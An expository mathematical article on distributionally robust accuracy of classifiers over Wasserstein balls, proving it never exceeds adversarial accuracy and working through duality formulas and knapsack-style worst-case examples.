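# Distributionally robust accuracy: worst-case classification over Wasserstein balls and its relation to adversarial accuracy

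## Test accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the Wasserstein distance

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns "cat" or "truck". The usual measure of a classifier's quality is test accuracy, the share of new examples it labels correctly. High test accuracy does not protect a classifier against small deliberate changes to its inputs. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) recounts work from 2013 onwards showing that an attacker can change a neural network's output by altering an image slightly, often in ways that a person cannot see.

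Two measures of accuracy account for such changes. Adversarial accuracy counts an input as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change of size at most ε. Distributionally robust accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any data distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the original one. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Both accuracies depend on how far each input is from the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong.

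### Labelled data and the error set

Labelled data are pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label. Let P be the joint distribution from which nature draws a random pair (X, Y). The inputs that carry one given label k have a distribution of their own, the class-conditional distribution for k. The clean accuracy of a classifier h is the probability that it labels an unmodified input correctly:

acc(h) = P(h(X) = Y).

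Nobody knows P for photographs, so researchers replace it with a test set of N examples, each with weight 1/N.

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, defines an error set B(h,k) for each label k, containing all inputs to which the classifier h gives a label other than k. For example, a photograph that h labels "truck" belongs to B(h,cat) but not to B(h,truck), whatever it shows. The clean error on class k is the probability of B(h,k) under the class-conditional distribution for k, and the overall clean error is the average of these class errors, weighted by how common each class is.

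All of these quantities can be computed in a one-dimensional example. Let the inputs be real numbers and the labels +1 and −1. Positive examples follow N(2,1), the normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and negative examples follow N(−2,1). The classifier returns the sign of x. Its error set is x ≤ 0 for the positive class and x ≥ 0 for the negative class. (The input 0 has neither sign and counts as an error for both.) A positive example is misclassified if it falls at least two standard deviations below its mean, which happens with probability Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By symmetry, negative examples have the same error rate, so the clean accuracy is 97.7% regardless of the proportions of the two classes.

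### Adversarial accuracy and the distance to error

Now fix a distance d between inputs and a radius ε ≥ 0. The adversarial accuracy of h at radius ε is the probability that h labels an input correctly and continues to do so everywhere within ε of it:

acc_ε(h) = P(h(x′) = Y for every x′ with d(X, x′) ≤ ε).

Setting ε = 0 gives back the clean accuracy. The complement, 1 − acc_ε(h), is the adversarial error.

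The true label stays fixed while the input moves. In the Gaussian example, an attacker may push a positive input from 0.3 to −0.2, where negative examples are more common, and the definition still counts a prediction of −1 as a mistake. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that under this convention even the best possible classifier can have a positive adversarial error. The error can be zero only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart. For photographs the convention is harmless as long as ε is too small to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else.

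The definition quantifies over every point of a ball, which is awkward to work with. A single number per example does the same job. Let D be the distance from an input X with true label Y to the error set B(h,Y):

D = inf { d(X, x′) : x′ in B(h,Y) }.

An input that h already gets wrong has D = 0. An attacker with radius ε succeeds on an example when the error set is within reach, so the adversarial error is

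1 − acc_ε(h) = P(D ≤ ε).

In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) write the standard model of adversarial classification in this form and call D the distance to misclassification.

The rewriting works only if the error set contains a point nearest to each input. Pydi and Jog give the example of the interval (0,1]. The point −ε is at distance exactly ε from this set, but an attacker who starts there and moves by ε reaches only 0, which is outside the set. A lemma in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that this problem does not arise for closed sets. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) count a tie between two labels as an error, which makes the error set closed if the label scores are continuous in the input. The sign classifier above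 likewise counts the input 0 as an error.

For a positive example in the Gaussian problem, D equals X when X is positive and 0 otherwise. So D ≤ ε exactly when X ≤ ε, which has probability Φ(ε − 2). At a radius of half a standard deviation (ε = 0.5), this probability is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%. The adversarial accuracy is therefore 93.3%, which is 4.4 percentage points below the test accuracy.

| Radius ε | Adversarial error P(D ≤ ε) | Adversarial accuracy |
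|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

The mean of D in this example is about 2.01. Dohmatob uses the mean distance to error as a measure of robustness in its own right, but it is coarse because very different distributions of D can have the same mean.

### The robustness curve

The middle column of the table gives values of the function F(t) = P(D ≤ t), the adversarial error at radius t. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) called this function a robustness curve and proposed it as a replacement for results at a single radius. F never decreases, and F(0) is the clean error.

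The order of two classifiers by adversarial accuracy can change with the radius. Suppose that every input of classifier A has D = 1, while classifier B has D = 0.3 on a fifth of its inputs and D = 3 on the rest. At ε = 0.5, A has an adversarial accuracy of 100% and B has 80%. At ε = 2, A's accuracy falls to zero, while B's is still 80%.

The rankings of real models also change with the radius. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the radius from the reference value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 17 models moved by at least five places under one common distance. On the larger ImageNet set, all ten models moved by at least two places under another common distance. Yet of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results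 for only one radius, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020).

Computing D exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. Scionis and colleagues estimate it with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the closest misclassified input. The distance an attack finds is at least D, and it is larger if the attack misses a closer misclassified input. The estimated curve therefore lies on or below the true F, which makes the model look at least as robust as it is.

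F also depends on the choice of d. The usual choices for images are the ℓ_2 norm, which is Euclidean length, and the ℓ_∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. For a linear classifier, which returns the sign of ⟨w,x⟩ + b, Göpfert and colleagues give closed forms for both distances to the decision boundary. The ℓ_2 distance is |⟨w,x⟩ + b| divided by the Euclidean length of w, and the ℓ_∞ distance is the same numerator divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

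The difference grows with the number of coordinates. Dohmatob discusses a problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which almost all features are very weak evidence of the label y = ±1. Each of these features is normally distributed with mean ηy, where η is small, and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 such features and η = 0.03, their average has standard deviation 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that returns the sign of the average therefore has clean accuracy Φ(3) = 99.9%. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label moves the average for a positive example from around 0.03 to around −0.03, so the adversarial accuracy is Φ(−3), about 0.1%. By the formulas above, a typical input lies 0.03 from the boundary in ℓ_∞ and 3 from it in ℓ_2. The Gaussian example on the line has only one coordinate, so all these norms agree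 there.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

D measures how far a single input is from being misclassified. Comparing two distributions of inputs requires a different kind of distance, which comes from the theory of optimal transport. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) traces the theory to a 1781 memoir in which Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of a given shape at the least cost.

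A coupling describes one way to move the sand. Formally, it is a joint distribution of two random points, X and X′, where X has the old distribution and X′ has the new one. For piles at finitely many places, it is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the amount of sand moved from old place i to new place j. The rows add up to the old piles, and the columns add up to the new ones. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) note in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that finding the table that takes the least work is the classical transportation problem of linear programming. A coupling may split a pile and send its parts to different places, which Monge's original formulation did not allow.

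The Wasserstein distance of order p, for finite p ≥ 1, is the cost of the best coupling when moving mass over a distance d costs d to the power p:

W_p = ( min over couplings of E[ d(X, X′)^p ] )^(1/p).

Suppose four piles, each with a quarter of the sand, lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres along a line and must end up at 0, 10, 20 and 34. One coupling leaves the first three piles alone and moves the last one 4 metres, so the average movement is 4/4 = 1 metre. Another moves the pile at 20 to 34 and the pile at 30 to 20, for an average of (14 + 10)/4 = 6 metres. No coupling has a smaller average than 1 metre, because the quarter of the sand that arrives at 34 must come from at least 4 metres away. Hence W_1 = 1. By the same reasoning, the least average squared movement is 16/4 = 4, and W_2 is its square root, 2.

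For p = ∞, the largest movement replaces the average, and W_∞ is the smallest possible value of that largest movement (ignoring movements with probability zero). Here it is 4. W_p approaches W_∞ as p grows. For these piles W_p = 4^(1 − 1/p), which is 2 at p = 2 and about 3.5 at p = 10.

Suppose instead that all four piles move by 1 metre, to 1, 11, 21 and 31. The average movement is the same as before, so W_1 is the same for both changes, but the higher-order distances differ.

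| Change to the four piles | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pile moves 1 metre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One pile moves 4 metres | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A bound on W_1 therefore allows a few long movements, provided that most of the mass stays where it is. A bound on W_2 also allows them but restricts them more, because W_2 is based on the average squared distance, and doubling a movement quadruples its contribution to that average. A bound on W_∞ limits every movement. Pydi and Jog state that W_∞ between two distributions is at most ε if and only if some coupling moves no mass by more than ε. Adversarial accuracy places the same restriction on each input.

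The table also shows the general ordering W_1 ≤ W_2 ≤ W_∞. To prove the first inequality, take the optimal coupling for W_2 and let M be the random distance it moves mass. The variance E[M²] − (E[M])² is nonnegative, so E[M] ≤ √(E[M²]) = W_2. W_1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings, so W_1 ≤ E[M] ≤ W_2. For the second inequality, take the optimal coupling for W_∞. It moves no mass farther than W_∞, so its root mean square distance is at most W_∞. W_2 is the smallest root mean square distance over all couplings, so W_2 ≤ W_∞. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) contains the general version, W_p ≤ W_q whenever p ≤ q.

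### Why the distance has to involve movement

Statisticians often compare distributions with an f-divergence instead (also written φ-divergence), which averages a convex function of the ratio of new to old probability at each point. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the new distribution puts mass where the old one had none. A distribution at finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from a test set of photographs can therefore only give new weights to the existing photographs. It can't include a photograph with slightly altered pixels, because that is a new point. Wasserstein distance doesn't have this restriction, and Bai and colleagues regard this as the key to capturing perturbed data. The contrast is less sharp for distributions that cover the whole line. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between N(2,1) and N(1.5,1) is only 0.125.

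The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that, among the common f-divergences, total variation and the likelihood divergence allow mass on new points, while Kullback–Leibler and Pearson's χ² do not. The f-divergences that allow it do not depend on how far away the new points are. Moving the last of the four piles from 30 metres to either 34 or 3,400 metres gives a total variation of one quarter.

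Gao and Kleywegt use images to show how misleading the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be. They compared the grey-level histogram of a low-contrast photograph with that of the true scene and that of a version too dark to make out. The divergence was 5.05 for the true scene and 2.33 for the dark version, so any Kullback–Leibler ball around the photograph's histogram that contains the true scene's histogram also contains the dark version's. In W_1 the true scene was closer, at 30.7 grey levels against 84.0 for the dark version.

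## Defining accuracy over a ball of distributions

The data distribution P describes pairs of an input and a label, whereas the Wasserstein distances so far compared distributions of inputs alone. Drawing a ball around P requires a distance between pairs, and therefore a price for changing a label. Dohmatob makes this price infinite:

d̃((x, y), (x′, y′)) = d(x, x′) if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise.

With W_1 computed from this cost, the distributionally robust accuracy of a classifier h at radius ε, or distributional accuracy for short, is

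dacc_1(h, ε) = inf { Q(h(X) = Y) : W_1(Q, P) ≤ ε }.

The classifier h is fixed, while the distribution Q of test examples varies over the ball, as if chosen by an attacker who knows h. This distributional attacker can move inputs by a mean distance of at most ε, whereas the pointwise attacker behind adversarial accuracy can move each input by at most ε.

### The price of changing a label

Let π_k be the share of examples with label k, and let P_k be the class-conditional distribution of their inputs. A coupling that moves any probability mass from one label to another has infinite average transport distance, so W_1(Q, P) is finite only if Q has the same class frequencies as P. The attacker can therefore change the distributions P_k but not the shares π_k. For example, if 60% of the examples under P are cats, then 60% are cats under every Q in the ball.

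The distance also splits by class. A coupling of finite cost moves cats to cats and trucks to trucks, so it consists of a separate coupling for each class. Its average cost is the average of the class costs, weighted by class frequency, and the cheapest coupling in every class gives the cheapest coupling overall. Hence

W_1(Q, P) = Σ_k π_k W_1(Q_k, P_k),

where Q_k is the class-conditional distribution under Q. Dohmatob does not write this identity out, but it follows directly from the cost.

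Suppose instead that changing a label has a finite cost κ, added to the cost of moving the input. The attacker can then produce an error by relabelling a correctly classified example without changing its input. The minimum cost of an error is now the smaller of D and κ. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker can relabel a tenth of all examples, which lowers any classifier's accuracy by at least ten percentage points, or to zero if it starts below 10%. This loss comes from wrong labels and doesn't depend on how sensitive the classifier is to input changes. If κ exceeds D for every example, relabelling never helps the attacker, and the worst case is the same as when κ is infinite.

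Ho-Nguyen and Wright define their ball with a general cost between input-label pairs, which can allow or forbid label changes. The cost they suggest for binary classification forbids them, as Dohmatob's does.

### A shared budget or one budget per class

Dohmatob's ball, the joint ball, limits the weighted average of the class distances, requiring Σ_k π_k W_1(Q_k, P_k) ≤ ε. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* uses a per-class ball, which requires W_1(Q_k, P_k) ≤ ε for every class. If every class distance is at most ε, so is their weighted average, so the joint ball contains every distribution in the per-class ball. The worst case over the joint ball is therefore at least as severe.

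The difference can be large. Suppose two classes are equally common, all positive examples are at 1 on the real line, all negative examples are at −4, and the classifier returns the sign of x. As before, the input 0 counts as an error for both classes, so D is 1 for positive examples and 4 for negative ones. Let ε = 0.5.

- With separate budgets, the attacker can move half of the positive mass to 0, for an average movement of 0.5 within that class. In the negative class the same budget moves only an eighth of the mass to 0. The overall error is (50% + 12.5%)/2 = 31.25%, which leaves an accuracy of 68.75%.
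- With a shared budget, the attacker can spend everything on the positive class and move all of it to 0. This moves half of the total mass by 1, for an average of 0.5, and the accuracy falls to 50%.

Rare classes are the most exposed when all classes share one budget. If a class makes up 1% of the examples, an attacker who uses the whole budget on it can move its inputs by 100ε on average. The joint definition suits questions about overall accuracy, but measuring each class's accuracy under a shift of a given size requires the per-class definition.

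Dohmatob's paper mixes the joint and per-class versions. The definition uses the joint ball. The corollary after it concerns the accuracy on a single class k, but its proof ends with an inequality for the joint ball. The mismatch is harmless because the proof works for any distribution P, including one in which every example has label k. Replacing P with P_k gives the per-class statement.

### Other orders

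The definition extends to any order p ≥ 1 by replacing W_1 with W_p:

dacc_p(h, ε) = inf { Q(h(X) = Y) : W_p(Q, P) ≤ ε }.

For finite p, the identity for the joint distance becomes W_p(Q, P)^p = Σ_k π_k W_p(Q_k, P_k)^p. For p = ∞, the joint distance is the largest class distance among classes with nonzero frequency, so the joint and per-class balls are the same.

The order p determines how far the attacker can move a small part of the data. If a share f of the inputs moves by a distance r and the rest stay put, the order-p mean of the distances moved is f^(1/p) r. This mean can't exceed ε, so r can be as large as ε f^(−1/p). For a tenth of the inputs, this limit is 10ε at p = 1, about 3.2ε at p = 2 and about 1.26ε at p = 10. As p grows, the limit approaches ε.

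Because W_p ≤ W_q whenever p ≤ q, the ball of radius ε shrinks as the order rises. A smaller ball gives the attacker fewer choices, so

dacc_1(h, ε) ≤ dacc_2(h, ε) ≤ … ≤ dacc_∞(h, ε).

Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the same chain for the per-class version and for general losses. (The thesis prints the preceding inequality between the distances the wrong way round, but the chain itself is correct.)

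### The central inequality

Distributional accuracy is never higher than adversarial accuracy at the same radius. For every classifier h, every ε ≥ 0 and every order p from 1 to ∞,

dacc_p(h, ε) ≤ acc_ε(h).

The proof turns the pointwise attack into a distribution. If a random example (X, Y) has a distance to error D that is positive and at most ε, the attack moves X to a nearest point of the error set B(h, Y). Otherwise X stays where it is. The label Y never changes, and Q* is the distribution of the resulting pairs.

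Under Q*, examples with D = 0 are still errors, those with 0 < D ≤ ε have become errors, and the rest are still correct. So the accuracy of h under Q* is 1 − P(D ≤ ε), which is acc_ε(h). No input has moved by more than ε and no label has changed, so W_∞(Q*, P) ≤ ε, and hence W_p(Q*, P) ≤ ε for every p. Q* therefore lies in every ball, and the lowest accuracy over each ball is at most acc_ε(h).

At p = ∞, distributionally robust accuracy equals adversarial accuracy. For any Q in the W_∞ ball, some coupling turns P into Q without moving any input by more than ε or changing its label. An input that ends up in the error set must have started within ε of it, so the error under Q is at most P(D ≤ ε). No distribution in the ball therefore gives h a higher error than Q* does, so dacc_∞(h, ε) = acc_ε(h).

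For finite p, Q* usually leaves part of the budget unused. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, the attack moves only the 4.4% of examples that lie between 0 and 0.5 on the correct side of the boundary. The average movement over all examples is about 0.013, a fortieth of what the W_1 ball allows. The distributional attacker can use the rest on inputs farther than 0.5 from the boundary, so the inequality is strict for this classifier.

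The infinite-order ball describes the pointwise attacker, but researchers in distributional robustness mostly work with finite orders. Pydi gives a reason from work by Bertsimas and colleagues. If the true distribution has unbounded support, as a normal distribution does, no W_∞ ball around a finite sample contains it, because however large the radius ε is, some of the distribution's mass lies farther than ε from every sample point. A finite-order ball can contain such a distribution if little enough of its mass lies that far away.

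### Conditions for the proof

The argument holds for any data distribution P, whether discrete or continuous, with any number of classes in any proportions, even if the classes overlap. It does assume that a nearest error point exists for each input. It also assumes that choosing one for every input gives a measurable function, because otherwise the moved examples have no well-defined distribution. Measurability is not a concern for a test set of N examples, since there are only N points to move.

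If the error set is not closed, an input may have no nearest error point. The attacker can then move each attackable input to any error point within ε, and the proof still holds for the original definition of adversarial accuracy, which imposes its condition on every x′ within ε.

The attacker may also have no single best distribution. Suppose that all inputs lie at −ε and the error set is the interval (0, 1] from the earlier example. The pointwise attacker can move each input only as far as 0, which is just outside the error set. The W_1 attacker can move a share ε/(ε + η) of the mass to a small positive number η, and this share approaches 1 as η shrinks. The distributional accuracy is therefore 0, but no distribution in the ball attains this value, so the definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum.

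Probability theory normally assigns probabilities to Borel sets, the sets built from open sets by repeated complements and countable unions. Pydi shows that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel error set for which the set of attackable inputs (those with an error within ε) is not Borel, so the adversarial error could be undefined. But Pydi also shows that the set of attackable inputs is always the continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends to sets of this kind, so the error has a value after all. To choose where each attackable input moves, Pydi constructs a measurable map that sends every attackable input into the error set and moves no input by more than ε. This construction works in any complete and separable metric space, such as the space of images with a fixed number of pixels. With this map in place of the nearest point, the inequality holds for every classifier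 with Borel error sets.

These distinctions make no difference in many models. Pydi proves that if the class-conditional distributions on a finite-dimensional space have densities, the points at distance exactly ε from the error set have probability zero. Counting errors at distance at most ε then gives the same result as counting those at distance strictly less than ε.

### Who proved the inequality

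Staib and Jegelka stated the inequality as a proposition in their 2017 paper *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. Their version covers all orders p from 1 to ∞ and uses a general loss function instead of the error count, with labels held fixed. The highest loss within ε of each input, averaged over the data, is at most the highest average loss over the W_p ball, with equality at p = ∞. Setting the loss to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer gives the inequality for accuracies.

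Staib and Jegelka's proof generalizes the one above. They move each input to the point within ε where the loss is highest, so the average p-th power of the distance moved is at most ε^p. They assume that such a point exists and that choosing it for every input yields a distribution. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* argues that this is not true in general. Pydi's later construction fixes this step when the loss is the error count.

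Dohmatob proved the inequality in 2019 for p = 1 and the error count, without citing Staib and Jegelka. The proof uses the duality formula, which expresses the worst-case error as a minimum over a single variable. It is longer than the proof by inclusion of balls, but it gives the worst-case error itself rather than only a bound.

The 2019 preprint of *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, part of which appeared at ICML 2020, contains the per-class version for all orders and general nonnegative losses. Its proof first shows that the pointwise attacker and the W_∞ attacker achieve the same loss. The pointwise attacker may randomise, choosing for each input and label a probability distribution over new inputs within ε. Every such strategy produces a distribution in the W_∞ ball, and every distribution in the ball comes from a coupling, which defines a random strategy.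 This is enough because the loss depends only on the new inputs and their labels. The inequality for other orders then follows because the balls are nested.

| Source | Ball | Orders | Loss | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staib and Jegelka | Joint | 1 to ∞ | General | Moving each input |
| Dohmatob | Joint | 1 | Error count | Duality |
| *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* | Per class | 1 to ∞ | General, nonnegative | Inclusion of balls |

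Ho-Nguyen and Wright credit the inequality to Corollary 1 of the last of these works, but Staib and Jegelka had stated it two years earlier. The per-class version is stronger because the joint ball contains the per-class ball, so the worst case over the joint ball is at least as bad.

### Using the inequality

An upper bound on adversarial accuracy is also an upper bound on distributional accuracy, and Dohmatob uses this to extend limits on robust classification to the distributional setting. Any lower bound on distributional accuracy also holds for adversarial accuracy.

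Staib and Jegelka use the second direction to reason from a sample to the population. Suppose the population lies within ε_1 of the training sample in W_p, and a classifier has a distributional accuracy of 80% on the sample at radius ε_1 + ε_2. By the triangle inequality, the ball of radius ε_2 around the population lies inside the larger ball around the sample. The classifier's adversarial accuracy on the population at radius ε_2 is therefore at least 80%. This argument is severely restricted if the distance between different labels is infinite. If half of the population are cats but a sample of 1,000 contains 497, the distance between sample and population is infinite and the premise fails. One can avoid this by comparing the class-conditional distributions one class at a time, or by making the distance between labels finite.

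Dohmatob calls distributional robustness "harder" than adversarial robustness in the sense that a classifier's distributional accuracy is at most its adversarial accuracy when both use the same ε and the same distance d between inputs. At different radii, either accuracy can be larger. The inequality also doesn't imply that distributional accuracy takes more computation to evaluate or to train for. For example, Staib and Jegelka propose a method for training against the distributional attacker that they say requires no more computation than standard adversarial training.

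## The duality formula for the worst-case error

The inclusion proof bounds distributional accuracy from above but doesn't give its value, and nobody can check the infinitely many distributions in the ball one by one. Duality reduces the search to a single number. Let err_1(h, ε) = 1 − dacc_1(h, ε) be the worst-case error, the highest error that h can have on a distribution in the W_1 ball. For every ε > 0,

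err_1(h, ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[(1 − λD)_+] }.

Here D is the distance to error of a random example from P, and (a)_+ equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The number λ is a penalty, measured in errors per unit of average distance.

### Replacing the budget with a price

The distributional attacker faces a hard limit, W_1(Q, P) ≤ ε. The Lagrangian, a standard device of constrained optimisation, removes the limit. It charges the attacker λ per unit of distance and credits the whole budget at the same rate:

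Q(h(X) ≠ Y) + λ(ε − W_1(Q, P)).

For any Q in the ball, the second term is at least zero, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the error under Q. The worst-case error is therefore at most the highest value of the Lagrangian over all distributions, inside the ball or not.

Without a shared limit, the attacker can decide about each example separately. Take a coupling that turns P into Q by moving each (X, Y) to some (X′, Y′). The error minus the transport charge is the average of

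1{h(X′) ≠ Y′} − λ d̃((X, Y), (X′, Y′)),

where the first term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The attacker picks the destination with the highest value for each example. Changing the label costs an infinite amount, so Y′ = Y. A correctly classified example that stays where it is scores 0 and costs nothing. If it moves to the nearest point of its error set, it scores 1 and costs λD. No other destination does better, because a farther error point costs more and a correct point scores nothing. An example that h already misclassifies has D = 0 and scores 1 for free. In every case the best net score is (1 − λD)_+. (If h makes no errors on some label anywhere, D is infinite for that class and its examples stay put.)

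When λ = 1/4, for example, an error at distance 3 has a penalty of 3/4 and a net score of 1/4. An error at distance 5 has a penalty of 5/4, which exceeds the gain of 1, so the attacker leaves that example unchanged. At distance 4 the penalty equals the gain. In general, 1/λ is the greatest distance at which the penalty does not exceed the gain.

Averaging the best net scores and adding back λε gives

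err_1(h, ε) ≤ λε + E[(1 − λD)_+] for every λ ≥ 0.

This bound is weak duality. It is loose if λ is too low, because the attacker in the relaxed problem can then cause more errors than the real budget allows, or if λ is too high, because the term λε is then large. The λ that minimises the right-hand side gives the best bound.

### Why the best bound is exact

Strong duality means the best of these bounds equals the worst-case error. Zhang, Yang and Gao derive this equality from the shape of the worst-case error as a function of ε in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022).

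The worst-case error is a concave function of the budget. Suppose one attack moves the mass an average distance of ε_1 and another moves it an average distance of ε_2. Applying each attack to half of the mass at every input moves the mass (ε_1 + ε_2)/2 on average and achieves the average of the two error rates. The worst-case error at the midpoint of two budgets is therefore at least the average of the worst-case errors at those budgets.

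A concave function on the positive numbers equals the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie above it. The lowest such line with slope λ has the intercept

sup over Q of { Q(h(X) ≠ Y) − λ W_1(Q, P) },

which is the attacker's best result at price λ. The height of this line at ε is λε plus the intercept, and the minimum of these heights over λ is the worst-case error. Only slopes λ ≥ 0 matter, because a larger budget never lowers the worst-case error. In convex analysis this is the fact that applying the Legendre transform twice recovers the original function.

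It remains to show that the intercept equals E[(1 − λD)_+]. No coupling can achieve more than the average of the best individual scores. Equality requires that the individual choices fit together, at least approximately, into a single coupling. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement the interchangeability principle and prove that the duality formula holds for every positive radius if and only if the principle holds for every λ > 0. The principle holds for any finite test set and for any distribution on a complete, separable metric space with its Borel sets, such as a distribution of labelled images.

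Earlier proofs needed more assumptions. Blanchet and Murthy's 2019 theorem, used by Dohmatob and by Ho-Nguyen and Wright, requires an upper semicontinuous loss. For the error count, this means that for each label, the set of misclassified inputs is closed. Gao and Kleywegt made the same assumption in 2016, although Zhang and colleagues later listed the 2016 theorem as covering arbitrary losses.

| Theorem | Transport cost | Requirement on the error sets |
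|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and Murthy | Lower semicontinuous | Closed |
| Gao and Kleywegt, 2016 version | Power of a metric | Closed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any measurable cost, including infinite values | Measurable |

The label-preserving transport cost d̃ takes infinite values, so it is not a metric in the usual sense. Gao and Kleywegt's theorem still applies when D is bounded. In that case, a finite penalty for label changes that exceeds every value of D gives the same worst case.

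The formula can fail at ε = 0. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all of the data lies at 0 on the real line and every other point is an error. The worst-case error is 0 at ε = 0 but 100% for any positive ε, because the attacker can then move all of the mass to errors. The dual expression equals 100% even at ε = 0. The error set in this example is not closed. When the error set is closed, the dual expression at ε = 0 equals the clean error, provided that the minimum is replaced by an infimum.

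### Buying the cheapest errors first

For a finite data set, one can find the worst case directly. Let example i have weight p_i and distance to error D_i, and let v_i be the part of its weight that the attacker turns into errors. The attacker's problem is to

maximise Σ v_i subject to Σ D_i v_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ v_i ≤ p_i.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright derive this problem from the duality formula by linear programming duality and identify it as a fractional knapsack problem, in which a person fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces. Here the capacity is ε, and every unit of mass is worth one unit of error. The best strategy is therefore to convert examples in increasing order of distance until the capacity is used up. Any other plan converts some mass while leaving nearer mass unconverted, and swapping the two frees capacity without reducing the error.

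Suppose there are ten equally weighted inputs with D = 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The classifier already gets the input with D = 0 wrong, and the attacker turns the others into errors in the order listed. Each row of the table gives the average movement and the error once every input up to the stated distance has become an error, and the movement needed for the next error.

| Inputs converted up to distance | Average movement | Error | Extra error per unit of further movement |
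|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 30% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 40% | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 50% | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 60% | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 70% | 1/6 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 80% | 1/8 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 90% | 1/10 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 100% | 0 |

With a budget of ε = 1, the attacker can cause errors on every input up to distance 3 and has 0.3 left. Moving the input at distance 4 would use 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the attacker can move only three quarters of its probability mass. The worst-case error is therefore 50% + 7.5% = 57.5%, and the distributional accuracy is 42.5%. The pointwise attacker with ε = 1 reaches only the inputs with D ≤ 1, which gives an error of 30%.

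The dual formula gives the same answer. At λ = 1/4, the net scores of the first five inputs are 1, 3/4, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the other five score 0. The average over all ten inputs is 0.325, and adding λε = 0.25 gives 0.575. Every value of λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst-case error, and the knapsack solution reaches 57.5%, so no attack can do better and no λ can give a smaller bound. Other values of λ give weaker bounds, such as 60% at λ = 1/3 and 58% at λ = 1/5.

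The minimiser λ* is the slope of the worst-case error at ε. In the example, λ* = 1/4, so increasing ε by 0.04 raises the worst-case error by one percentage point. The attacker moves no point farther than 1/λ* = 4.

At very small budgets, a single input can determine this slope. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that if ε is at most the smallest value of p_i D_i among the correctly classified inputs, the worst-case error is the clean error plus ε/η, where η is the smallest positive distance to error. In the example, this holds up to ε = 0.1, and the worst-case error in that range is 10% + ε.

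### The worst distribution

The knapsack solution also gives a worst-case distribution. In the example, the attacker moves the four correctly classified inputs with D ≤ 3 to their nearest error points. It splits the mass of the input at distance 4, moving 0.075 to the nearest error point and leaving 0.025 in place. The average distance moved is 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 2 + 3) + 0.075 × 4 = 1, which is the whole budget.

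Splitting an input, such as a photograph, can be read as a randomised attack that alters it with probability 3/4. An attacker who must move each input whole can get five inputs misclassified, including the one that was already wrong, for an error of 50%. With N equally weighted inputs, banning splits lowers the worst-case error by less than 1/N, because at most one input needs to be split.

Gao and Kleywegt show that this structure is general. If a loss has a worst-case distribution around N data points, it has one with at most N + 1 points, in which at most one data point splits. Their proof of strong duality constructs nearly worst-case distributions from the optimality conditions for the dual variable. At its optimal value, one transport plan uses no more than the budget and another uses at least the budget, up to a small tolerance, and a mixture of the two uses all of it. In the example,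 where the budget is 1, converting every input closer than 4 uses 0.7 and gives an error of 50%, while also converting the input at 4 uses 1.1 and gives 60%. Mixing these plans in proportions 1/4 and 3/4 uses exactly 1 and gives 57.5%.

### The formula for order p

For a finite order p, the attacker pays the p-th power of the distance out of a budget of ε^p. The formula becomes

err_p(h, ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + E[(1 − λD^p)_+] }.

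The greedy order stays the same, because raising distances to a power does not change which is larger. But moving distant inputs uses relatively more of the budget, and the attacker stops at the distance λ*^(−1/p).

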